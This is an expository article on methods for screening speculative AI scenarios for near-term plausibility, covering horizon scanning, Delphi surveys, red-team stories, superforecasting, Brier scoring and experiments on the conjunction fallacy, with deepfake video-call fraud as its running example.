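# Screening speculative AI scenarios for near-term plausibility: the methods and their track records

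## What screening a scenario involves

A scenario describes a possible event, usually as several linked steps. Screening sorts scenarios by whether they could happen, how soon and how likely they are, so that a government, company or research group can focus on a few. Many scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) come from novels and films, and others from analysts who publish detailed accounts of the coming years. Officials and laboratory staff have to decide which ones call for work now, which generally means those that could happen in the near term, up to about three years ahead.

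International policy already draws on the results of screening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, used scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers a range of outcomes. Such material comes from four practices: horizon scanning, technology foresight, red-team scenario building and superforecasting. All four depend on measurements of what existing AI systems can do.

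### Four questions inside "is this realistic?"

In one scenario, a fraudster uses a cloned face and voice to pose as a company's chief executive on a live video call, and a finance clerk makes a large payment on the supposed executive's orders.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues speculated that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". Whether that was realistic in 2018 depends on which of four things the person asking wanted to know.

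- **Could it happen at all?** Yes. No law of nature stood in the way.
- **Was it feasible, that is, achievable with technology that existed or was close?** Partly. Brundage and colleagues reported that AI systems could produce still images nearly indistinguishable from photographs, and that companies were already commercialising software that imitated individual voices. A convincing face in live conversation was the missing part.
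- **By when?** They restricted themselves to technology that existed at least as a research demonstration or was plausible within five years. That gives a loose date, which "perhaps eventually" loosens further.
- **How likely was it?** They gave no number. They cautioned that some of their scenarios might prove technically impossible within five years, and that others might be possible and still never occur.

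The last caution is why the questions should be kept separate. Software for cloning a face could exist for years before any thief preferred it to a forged email, which costs almost nothing. An estimate of likelihood needs a population as well as a date, because the chance that some company falls for the trick within three years is far higher than the chance that one particular company does. Such impersonation has since occurred. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) cites 2019 newspaper reports of a theft that used voice-mimicking software, and *Personhood credentials* (2024) reports that there had been convincing deepfaked video calls of executives by 2024.

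Everyday language blurs the question of whether a scenario is plausible with the question of how probable it is. "Plausible" usually means credible enough to be worth analysing, which is a weaker and more disputed claim than "probable". A claim that something is probable should come with a number and a date. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how a vague phrase may have misled President Kennedy. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at roughly a 30% chance of success, and told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it to mean something better.

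### The four practices

**Horizon scanning** is an organised search for early signs of change, followed by filtering and ranking. Its main users are governments. Britain has built it into central policy making, and Singapore, the Netherlands and Switzerland have made similar efforts, according to *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a committee report from the US National Academies. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Scans mostly start from short notes. In the British process, the suggested contribution is one item a week from each participant, written up in no more than a page and drawn from journals, news or social media. Many scans then score the items on criteria such as credibility, novelty, likelihood, impact and the time left to prepare.

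A horizon scan produces a short list of issues with rough dates, usually without probabilities. In a 2017 scan of biological engineering, the panel cut 70 candidate issues to 20 and sorted them into those likely to matter within five years, in five to ten, and later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge tends to limit its panels' numerical judgements to the expected timeframe and the priority of further research. A scan may also exclude the near term, since the official British definition of horizon scanning, repeated in the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), concerns matters "beyond the Parliamentary term".

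**Technology foresight** is the structured study of long-run technical change, often through expert surveys, to guide policy. Japan has one of the longest traditions. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, date its surveys from 1971. For the 2019 round, NISTEP, the science policy institute that runs them, wrote 702 topics covering the years to 2050 and received answers from 6,697 experts. The experts rated each topic's importance for Japan and chose the five-year band in which it would first be technically achieved anywhere in the world. The resulting table of expected dates and priorities can help assess a scenario's feasibility and timing. For example, such a panel could estimate when live face cloning will arrive, but not whether thieves would find it worth using.

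The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately. An organiser sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, with reasons, and they may then revise their own. This repeats for a set number of rounds, or until opinions agree or stop changing. Anonymity is meant to stop one forceful person from swaying the rest. The group's answer is usually the median. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), some researchers object that the push for consensus suppresses valuable information.

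Yokoo and Koshiba found that repeated rounds brought opinions closer together, especially on dates, and that for around a fifth of topics the expected date became two or three years later between rounds. Such agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since a group can converge on the wrong year. CSER's researchers often use a variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which does not aim for consensus. Participants argue openly and then submit their final estimates in private.

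**Red-team scenario building** asks a group to think like an adversary, or to imagine that something has failed, and write down how it happened. The National Research Council describes two related methods. In a war game, live players act out responses to a new capability. In backcasting, planners imagine a future and work backwards through the steps needed to reach it. The main input is what the participants know. Brundage and colleagues began with a 2017 workshop at Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

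One way to screen a scenario is to write it as a story. In one story by Brundage and colleagues, a cleaning robot joins the finance ministry's own robots in an underground car park, rides up with them in the lift, and explodes some time later when it recognises the minister. Writing the story tests feasibility because the writer has to supply a means for every step, and a step the writer cannot explain may be one the technology cannot perform. The exercise also suggests signposts, which are early events to watch for. It does not give a probability, and Brundage and colleagues stated that their stories were not definitive forecasts.

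**Superforecasting** grew out of four yearly tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, in which five university teams looked for the best ways to forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year it grouped the most accurate 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues, who belonged to the project, report that these people stayed accurate in later years, whereas a group that had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

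Selecting forecasters by their record matters because, as specialists told the National Academies committee, age, publications, qualifications and years of experience do not explain how well an expert predicts. Intelligence agencies, companies and public bodies now commission superforecasters, who give a probability in answer to a precisely worded question with a deadline. Theirs is the only one of the four practices aimed directly at likelihood, but someone must first turn the scenario into such a question.

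Organisations often combine these practices. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* starts with horizon scanning, with crowd forecasts as one source, and then uses scenarios to explore the identified risks.

### How forecasters keep score

A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known. Forecasters call settling a question its resolution, and the rule for doing so has to be set beforehand. For the video-call fraud, the rule might require that by 31 December 2021 a court or police force publicly confirms that a company paid at least $100,000 on the orders of an impostor with a computer-generated face on a live video call. A recorded clip would not count, and neither would a loss that the company kept quiet. Writing such a rule can remove much of a scenario's vagueness and much of what makes it alarming.

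The usual measure is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave the fraud 10% would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the deadline passed without one, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happened. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula, which IARPA used, adds the squared gaps for both outcomes and so doubles every figure. Scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

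Calibration and base rates help in interpreting an average score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will occur. A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Suppose a ministry lists 20 threats and two of them occur before the deadline.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
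|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0% on all 20 | 0.100 |
| Knows only the base rate | 10% on all 20 | 0.090 |
| Can tell the threats apart | 60% on the two that arrive, 5% on the other 18 | 0.018 |

A forecaster who gives every threat the base rate is perfectly calibrated but no use for screening, because the forecasts don't separate likely threats from unlikely ones. One who dismisses them all misses the two that happen and still scores almost as well. When most items on a list never happen, a good average score can hide the failures that matter, and with rare events it may take more than a thousand forecasts to tell skill from luck.

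Base rates are hard to find for new technology. In 2018, for example, nobody could count past frauds by cloned video. The Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to consider several reference classes, meaning groups of comparable past events, before looking at the details of the case. For cloned-video fraud, these might include impersonation by email or telephone, and the time criminals took to adopt earlier tools. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt whether probabilities apply to one-off events. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that the estimate depends on which class the forecaster chooses.

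### Two ways to be wrong

Screening can reject a scenario that later happens or pass one that never does. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. With a looser threshold, screeners miss fewer scenarios that will happen but waste more effort on those that will not.

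The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 10% for something that happens as much as a forecast of 90% for something that does not. Both score 0.81, where 0 is perfect. In practice, the two errors seldom do equal harm. Suppose a company requires staff to call executives back on a known number before any large payment. The calls take up $20,000 of working time a year, and a successful fraud would cost $2 million. If the rule always works, it pays for itself once the yearly chance of fraud passes 1%, so a 5% scenario justifies action by that company even though it will probably not happen. A law against voice-cloning software would need a much higher probability to justify it, because it would also affect people who use the software to replace a voice they have lost.

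Dismissing a scenario can cause losses even when there is no attacker. The National Research Council attributes large business losses to early forecasts of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet that did not account for how falling prices and growing networks of users would multiply the value of each. IBM lost the personal computer market, and Xerox never profited from its pioneering work on graphical interfaces.

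### What counts as evidence that screening works

Practitioners disagree about whether accuracy is the right test. The National Academies committee calls the "hit rate" an inappropriate measure for horizon scanning, whose purpose, in its view, is not prediction. It adds that an early warning can look like a mistake if people act on it and prevent the problem. The National Research Council would judge a forecast by whether decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it.

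Both points have merit, but screening results should still be checked, because a panel that ranks threats or estimates when they will occur makes claims that can later be compared with events. The National Research Council concedes that only hindsight can show whether a decision was good. Researchers have gathered seven kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in what they can establish.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
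|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Work out what follows from the meaning of "plausible" or from the rules of probability | How people behave in practice |
| Controlled experiment | Give comparable groups different material and compare their judgements | Whether the effect holds outside the experiment |
| Documented exercise | Record what a scan, war game or workshop did and who used the result | What would have happened without it |
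| Retrospective scoring | Compare old predictions with events after their date | Whether warnings changed the outcome |
| Tournament | Score many people's probabilities on the same questions | Questions with distant or disputed answers |
| Panel survey | Collect experts' current expectations | Whether the experts are right |
| Measurement | Test what AI systems can do now and follow the trend | Whether anyone will use the ability, and for what |

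Retrospective scoring comes closest to a track record, but it is easy to do badly. The 2017 biological engineering scan listed human genome editing among the issues likely to matter within five years, and the first genome-edited babies were born in 2018, as the National Academies committee notes. One striking hit among 20 issues is weak evidence of the panel's judgement. A fair count would also cover what happened with the other 19 issues, the 50 candidates the panel dropped, and any issues that mattered in those years but that nobody had proposed.

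## What "plausible" means, and why detail makes a scenario less likely

Scenario writers usually ask whether their scenarios are plausible, but they disagree about what the word means. Some use it to mean a looser kind of probability, while others use it so they can leave probability out.

### Why scenario planners avoid probabilities

One popular method, called Intuitive Logics, starts from an issue that worries an organisation and the forces that might drive it. The planners group related forces into clusters and write down the two most extreme outcomes for each cluster that they still find plausible. They then pick the two clusters with the most uncertainty and the greatest impact, cross their outcomes to make a grid of four boxes, and write a story for each box, without assigning probabilities at any stage.

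Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) set out the reasons in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. A probability reflects what people know when they assign it. If they know little, they may give an extreme outcome a low probability and then ignore it for that reason. Assigning probabilities also means listing the possibilities in advance, and a surprise is often something nobody listed. A panel asked in 2018 for the probability of live video fraud, with no past cases to count, might have answered close to zero. If asked whether the fraud was plausible, the panel might have thought harder about how a thief would do it.

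That case depends on people understanding "plausible" as broader than "probable", and Derbyshire and colleagues found that they don't. In a simulated planning exercise during the coronavirus pandemic, participants gave extreme high and low values for outcomes related to either further waves of the virus or the UK housing market. Some were asked for "probable" extremes, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The values from the first two groups did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood the two words in much the same way. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values. The experiment measured the spread of the estimates, so it cannot show that the wider ones were more accurate.

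Other writers on scenarios think planners can combine plausibility and probability in several ways rather than choosing between them. If a screening panel gives each threat a probability, anyone can score its forecasts. That check is lost if the panel only calls every threat plausible, because no outcome would prove it wrong.

### Attempts to pin the word down

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann tries to define "plausible" by relating it to similar terms, listed below. Each term adds a condition to the one above it.

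| Term | Condition | Nordmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Involves no contradiction | A perpetual-motion machine qualifies; a circle with corners does not |
| Physically possible | Breaks no law of nature | Time travel qualifies, in his view; a perpetual-motion machine does not |
| Technically possible | Lies within human ability and the planet's conditions | An economy that runs on hydrogen qualifies; a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan does not |
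| Feasible | Fits the infrastructure, money, law and customs of the time | Horse-drawn buses qualify; a tunnel under the Atlantic does not |
| Plausible | Is easy to imagine, and would not greatly surprise us | Horse-drawn buses do not qualify today |
| Probable | Has a high enough probability to count as likely | Events that warrant steps to promote or prevent them |

Nordmann's "feasible" covers money and law as well as engineering, so it is a stricter test than whether the technology exists or is close to existing. His "plausible" depends on how surprised someone would be, which varies from person to person. In 2018 a cloned face on a video call probably would have surprised the finance clerk, but might not have surprised a bank's fraud investigators very much. Nordmann accepts that people will argue about where a particular scenario belongs, but he thinks the order of the terms is beyond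 dispute.

Other researchers have tried to tie judgements of plausibility to evidence. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They turned this into a set of indications to check, and illustrated them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) built quality criteria for crisis-management scenarios and tested whether different raters reached the same verdict. Checklists like these make a judgement easier to inspect and repeat but, as with a Delphi panel, raters can agree and still be wrong.

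Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes her NanoFutures project at Arizona State University, in which researchers wrote short descriptions of products that might come from nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The ideas came from research papers, popular science and science fiction. Scientists and engineers then said whether each product was possible and what would have to change. A senior scientist immediately approved a system that would read the DNA in waste water to screen large populations. Another product was a brain chip that would feed in information while its owner rested. The reviewers replaced the single chip with a network because too little was known about where memory works in the brain.

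An engineer rejected the idea of a tattoo whose magnetic ink would shift into new designs under the skin. He showed with equations that the magnet would pull the ink out of the skin instead of moving it sideways, and then used the same effect to propose a removable tattoo. Selin concludes that participants defined plausibility locally, through a balance of creative discussion and expert checking, and that what is plausible now may not be in the future. The tattoo example suggests a limit to this view, since discussion could change the product and the route to it but not the force of the magnet.

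The reviewers' approval was also weaker evidence than it might seem. Most of them already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. When they objected that nobody was yet doing the work, the facilitator asked whether the device would work if one technical hurdle were removed. Reviewers could say yes without believing that anyone would clear the hurdle.

Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, distinguishes two uses of the word. As a filter, it limits which scenarios deserve analysis. As an aid to imagination, it helps people think about futures they would not otherwise have considered. The tattoo example shows both, since the objection that ruled out one product led the engineer to another. Screening needs the filter, while red-team writing depends more on the aid to imagination. Confusing the two can mislead readers. A workshop may keep an unlikely story because it provokes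 a good discussion, but if the story later appears on a ministry's list of plausible threats, readers may wrongly assume that it had been screened.

### When an "if" becomes a "when"

Nordmann (2007) had already attacked questions like the NanoFutures facilitator's. *If and Then* is about the ethics of nanotechnology, a field in which people were debating immortality, mind-reading machines and humans with new senses. It describes a recurring kind of sentence that opens with a technology that might be possible and goes on to a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as "If machines can connect directly to brains, they will threaten privacy by reading minds." By the end of the sentence, the reader is worrying about privacy and assumes the machines will exist.

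One of Nordmann's examples concerns life extension. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to shortening this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is already complicit in murder.

Another example is the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002, and the minutes suggested that similar progress might bring communication close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that readers used to steady exponential progress in computing would take "if present trends continue" as a near certainty. The two measurements, four years apart, could support very different forecasts. Adding the same amount each year gives about 170 bits a minute by 2020,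 or some 20 letters, which is far slower than speech. Multiplying by the same factor each year gives more than a million bits a minute, which is far faster.

Nordmann thought such reasoning rewarded credulity and wasted ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource. He did not object to every claim about the future. In the case of climate change, he wrote, the public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it without assuming any scientific breakthrough.

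In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann describes a problem he calls "plausibility squared". Arrests before a crime might be plausible in a world with mind-reading machines, but someone also has to judge whether that world could plausibly develop from ours. Nordmann doubts that foresight methods can settle such double judgements. He recommends either reducing them to claims about current trends or treating the imagined world as a thought experiment and asking only whether it would be desirable.

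Probability is a simpler way to handle many of these cases, though Nordmann does not use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that mind-reading machines will exist by some date, and a 90% chance that the police would use them if they did. The scenario as a whole then has a 4.5% chance. A discussion that starts by assuming the machines exist covers only the 90%.

Defenders of speculative ethics replied that avoiding speculation would leave science without ethical guidance. Their point is strongest early in a technology's development, because people cannot predict its effects until others have adopted it, and by then it is hard to change. Selin gives this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason for her project. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, adds that speculation about computing can bring out values and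 questions that people would otherwise miss.

The defenders also argued that an unlikely event can be worth preparing for if the harm would be severe enough. Calling executives back before large payments is a small example. Nordmann resists this argument in extreme cases. A black hole from a particle collider could destroy the Earth, but he considers that scenario simply implausible however bad the result would be. Both positions are reasonable for the cases they address. Multiplying harm by probability works when someone can estimate the probability to within a factor of a few, but it gives little guidance when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million.

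Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that the defenders had ignored what else ethicists could have done with their time. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which can greatly help patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and personalities.

Urueña (2022) replies to Nordmann in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, which distinguishes four ways of dealing with the future: predicting it, planning for it strategically, exploring alternatives, and critically examining the futures other people promise. He argues that Nordmann's criticisms rest on a narrow idea of anticipation as knowledge of what is coming, and that they strengthen the case for critical examination.

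That defence does little for screening, because anyone who sorts scenarios by how soon and how likely they are is making predictions. Much of Nordmann's objection therefore still applies. A claim about consequences should carry the probability of the "if" it starts from, and every scenario that passes screening leaves less time for the others. Limited time is a reason to screen carefully, but it does not justify refusing to speculate. Nordmann moved in this direction. In 2007 he wrote that distinguishing better from worse ways of constructing scenarios was not important, but two years later he and Rip wanted "reality checks", because it was hard to know which predictions were plausible enough to merit action.

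Nordmann's treatment of AI also shows how the objection can go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring even odds from uncertainty, but Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility. AI has since advanced so far that a 2050 without human-level AI is now the scenario that needs defending. Nordmann was right that failing to prove something impossible does not make it likely, but it does not make it unlikely either.

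### One exact story, or any event of its kind

Each step added to a scenario is one more thing that has to happen. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. Added detail therefore tends to make a scenario less likely, even as it makes the story easier to picture. Experiments show that people still often judge the more detailed version to be more likely.

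The video-call fraud can be split into four steps. The numbers here are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can fake a face on a live call goes on sale within three years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A gang uses it against a large company | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The finance clerk believes the caller | 0.5 | 0.28 |
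| The payment goes through before anyone stops it | 0.6 | 0.168 |

No single step is unlikely, but the whole story has only about a one in six chance. If the writer adds that the gang impersonates the chief executive rather than another manager, a detail with a 0.5 chance, the probability falls to 0.084.

The multiplication is correct only if each number assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a sceptic instead estimates each step from scratch. The chance that a payment goes through is then 0.168, which is already the chance of the whole scenario, because nobody can pay the impostor unless the other three things have happened. The four from-scratch figures are 0.8, 0.56, 0.28 and 0.168. Multiplying them counts the same doubts several times and gives about 0.02, roughly an eighth of the correct figure.

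The figure of 0.168 is the chance of only this version of the fraud. The gang could cause much the same loss by succeeding with a second clerk after failing with the first, playing a recorded clip, or telephoning with a cloned voice. The chance of the loss is therefore at least as high as the chance of the most likely route to it, and usually higher.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that criminals make a thousand crude attempts over three years, each on a different company and each with a 0.001 chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 0.63, compared with 0.001 for any single company.

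Real attempts are seldom independent, because they rely on the same software and the same habits among clerks. Suppose the method has a 0.5 chance of not working in those three years, and that each attempt otherwise has a 0.002 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success drops to about 0.43. Shared causes raise both the chance that no fraud succeeds and the chance that many do.

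Anyone screening scenarios therefore has to state whether they are judging one exact story or any event of that type. A ministry that drops everything below 25% would drop the four-step story at 17% and keep the general threat at 63%, or at 43% allowing for shared causes. The distinction also affects which defence is worth buying. Calling an executive back on a known number works against a fake face, a cloned voice and a forged email, so a company can weigh its cost against the chance of any of them. Software that looks for flaws in a video image works only against fake video, so the company has to weigh its price against that chance alone.

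### Films and novels as evidence

Films and novels are usually far more detailed than planners' scenarios, and they are often the first thing people mention when discussing AI. Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of AI, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time he tried to introduce advanced AI, his listeners brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought they treated the films as something like historical cases, not as prophecies. For example, if someone supposed that people built a very intelligent machine, someone else would object that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

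Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. In a discussion of whether brain–computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had one and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he too was using fiction as evidence.

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for distrusting stories as forecasts. The first is that writers have to entertain. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though that may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. The second is that a novelist has to settle on one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. To show how odd a novel written like a forecast would be, Yudkowsky wrote a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability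 and a crowbar with 20%.

He also measures the problem in bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the *Matrix* scenario, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a "100-bit proposition". This illustrative figure means that the scenario starts as one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds would still be four to one against it. Six more bits would bring its probability to about 94%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skip that step. A less detailed claim, such as that AI systems might one day harm people against their makers' wishes, needs far fewer bits.

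Defenders of fiction reply that it can suggest possibilities even if it provides no evidence for them. A novel may describe one that the reader had never considered and so had given no probability. The reader then needs other evidence to judge how likely it is. Nordmann makes a similar concession about thought experiments, writing that philosophers take improbable scenarios "seriously enough to generate insights from them" but not seriously enough to believe them.

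The reply has some merit, and Yudkowsky partly accepts it. He agrees that an author's choice deserves some weight as a sign of what the author expects, provided that readers remember the author may have made it for the plot instead. How much weight a particular writer deserves should depend on that writer's scored record. Yudkowsky still worries that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. A panel that starts from *The Terminator* may spend the day on robot armies and never discuss fraud. Panels could guard against this by having members write down their own candidate scenarios before anyone mentions a film.

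## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run controlled experiments on how reading, imagining or explaining a story about an event affects people's estimates of its probability. Each group receives a different version, and the differences should either leave the probability unchanged or lower it, so if the estimate goes up, the increase must be due to the presentation.

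### Judging the longer story likelier

The best-known evidence that people break the conjunction rule comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

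Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and "feminist" fits her much better than "bank teller" does.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

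A group of 245 students showed a similar pattern when judging a natural disaster. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a flood on that scale caused by an earthquake in California, and their average was 3.1%.

Causes and motives seem to strongly affect how probable people think an event is, which is a difficulty for scenario writers because their job is to supply them. In another problem, students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. The added motive rules out killings for revenge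 or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability.

In another test, 58% of 115 students wrongly thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. To see whether the causal link between age and heart attacks contributed to this error, Tversky and Kahneman asked instead about the probability that one man had had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%.

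Expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank the symptoms that a woman with a blood clot in her lungs might have. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, and shortness of breath is typical. When the list included both paralysis alone and paralysis with breathlessness, about nine in ten doctors ranked the combination higher. Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when the Linda question gave them only two descriptions to compare, but trained and untrained people did equally badly when the two descriptions were part of a longer list.

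### Is it really an error?

The Istanbul result does not necessarily show faulty reasoning. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not considered, in which case the 0.14% was too low and the 0.47% may have been reasonable. Neither event happened in 1983, but that does not show which forecast was better. The squared errors are about 0.000002 and 0.00002, and no realistic number of questions would separate forecasters on differences that small.

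The size of the gap matters more for screening than its cause. Suppose a ministry shows one panel a vivid account of a cloned chief executive on a video call and another panel a single line about payment fraud. It cannot compare the two panels' estimates, because either the story inflated one or the lack of a story lowered the other.

Another objection is that people may take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either, which would be a larger group. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, pressed this point against Kahneman, and in 2001 the two ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter and mixed results. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the work with 1,032 people recruited online, following a plan registered in advance. Each participant estimated how many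 of 100 people like Linda fitted one description.

| Description | Average estimate out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 19.6 |

The third wording is clumsy but rules out the "either" reading, and it made no difference. The effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from an artistic family. Participants estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, which is the right order. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context. Researchers are still studying its cause, and Marshall and Meins (2025) retested Tversky and Kahneman's explanation in three studies in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*.

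People may also prefer the detailed version because it tells them more. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They doubt that this explains the fallacy, because people still committed it when money was at stake. In one game, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses.

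Tversky and Kahneman note that they designed their problems to produce the fallacy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Red-team exercises often ask people to suppose that an attack has succeeded and to explain how. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested something similar on 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did students who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carter's win does not show that the first group had good reason for its higher estimates, because the experimenter chose what each student imagined, and that choice gave them no evidence about how people would vote.

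Carroll proposed that people find an event more likely after simply imagining it, without having to invent reasons for it, because they treat whatever comes to mind easily as more probable.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and also found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and asking how well it would account for what they know. While they do so, they interpret evidence in its light, look for more evidence that fits, and give less thought to other possibilities. On this view, temporarily treating a possibility as fact is enough to raise confidence in it.

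That gives experimental support to Nordmann's complaint about sentences that open with "if" and end as though the "if" had come true. It also suggests that people who have spent a day of a red-team exercise explaining how an attack succeeded may be the wrong people to ask afterwards how likely it is, even though they know the most about it. A ministry could collect their estimates before the exercise starts, or ask someone who took no part. A rise in the team's estimates may be justified if the exercise taught them something about feasibility, but comparing their estimates from before and after would at least show how big the rise was.

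### Naming more possibilities

Probability judgements also change when someone breaks a general category into specific cases. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads that description of it. If A covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then naming them usually raises the support:

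s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

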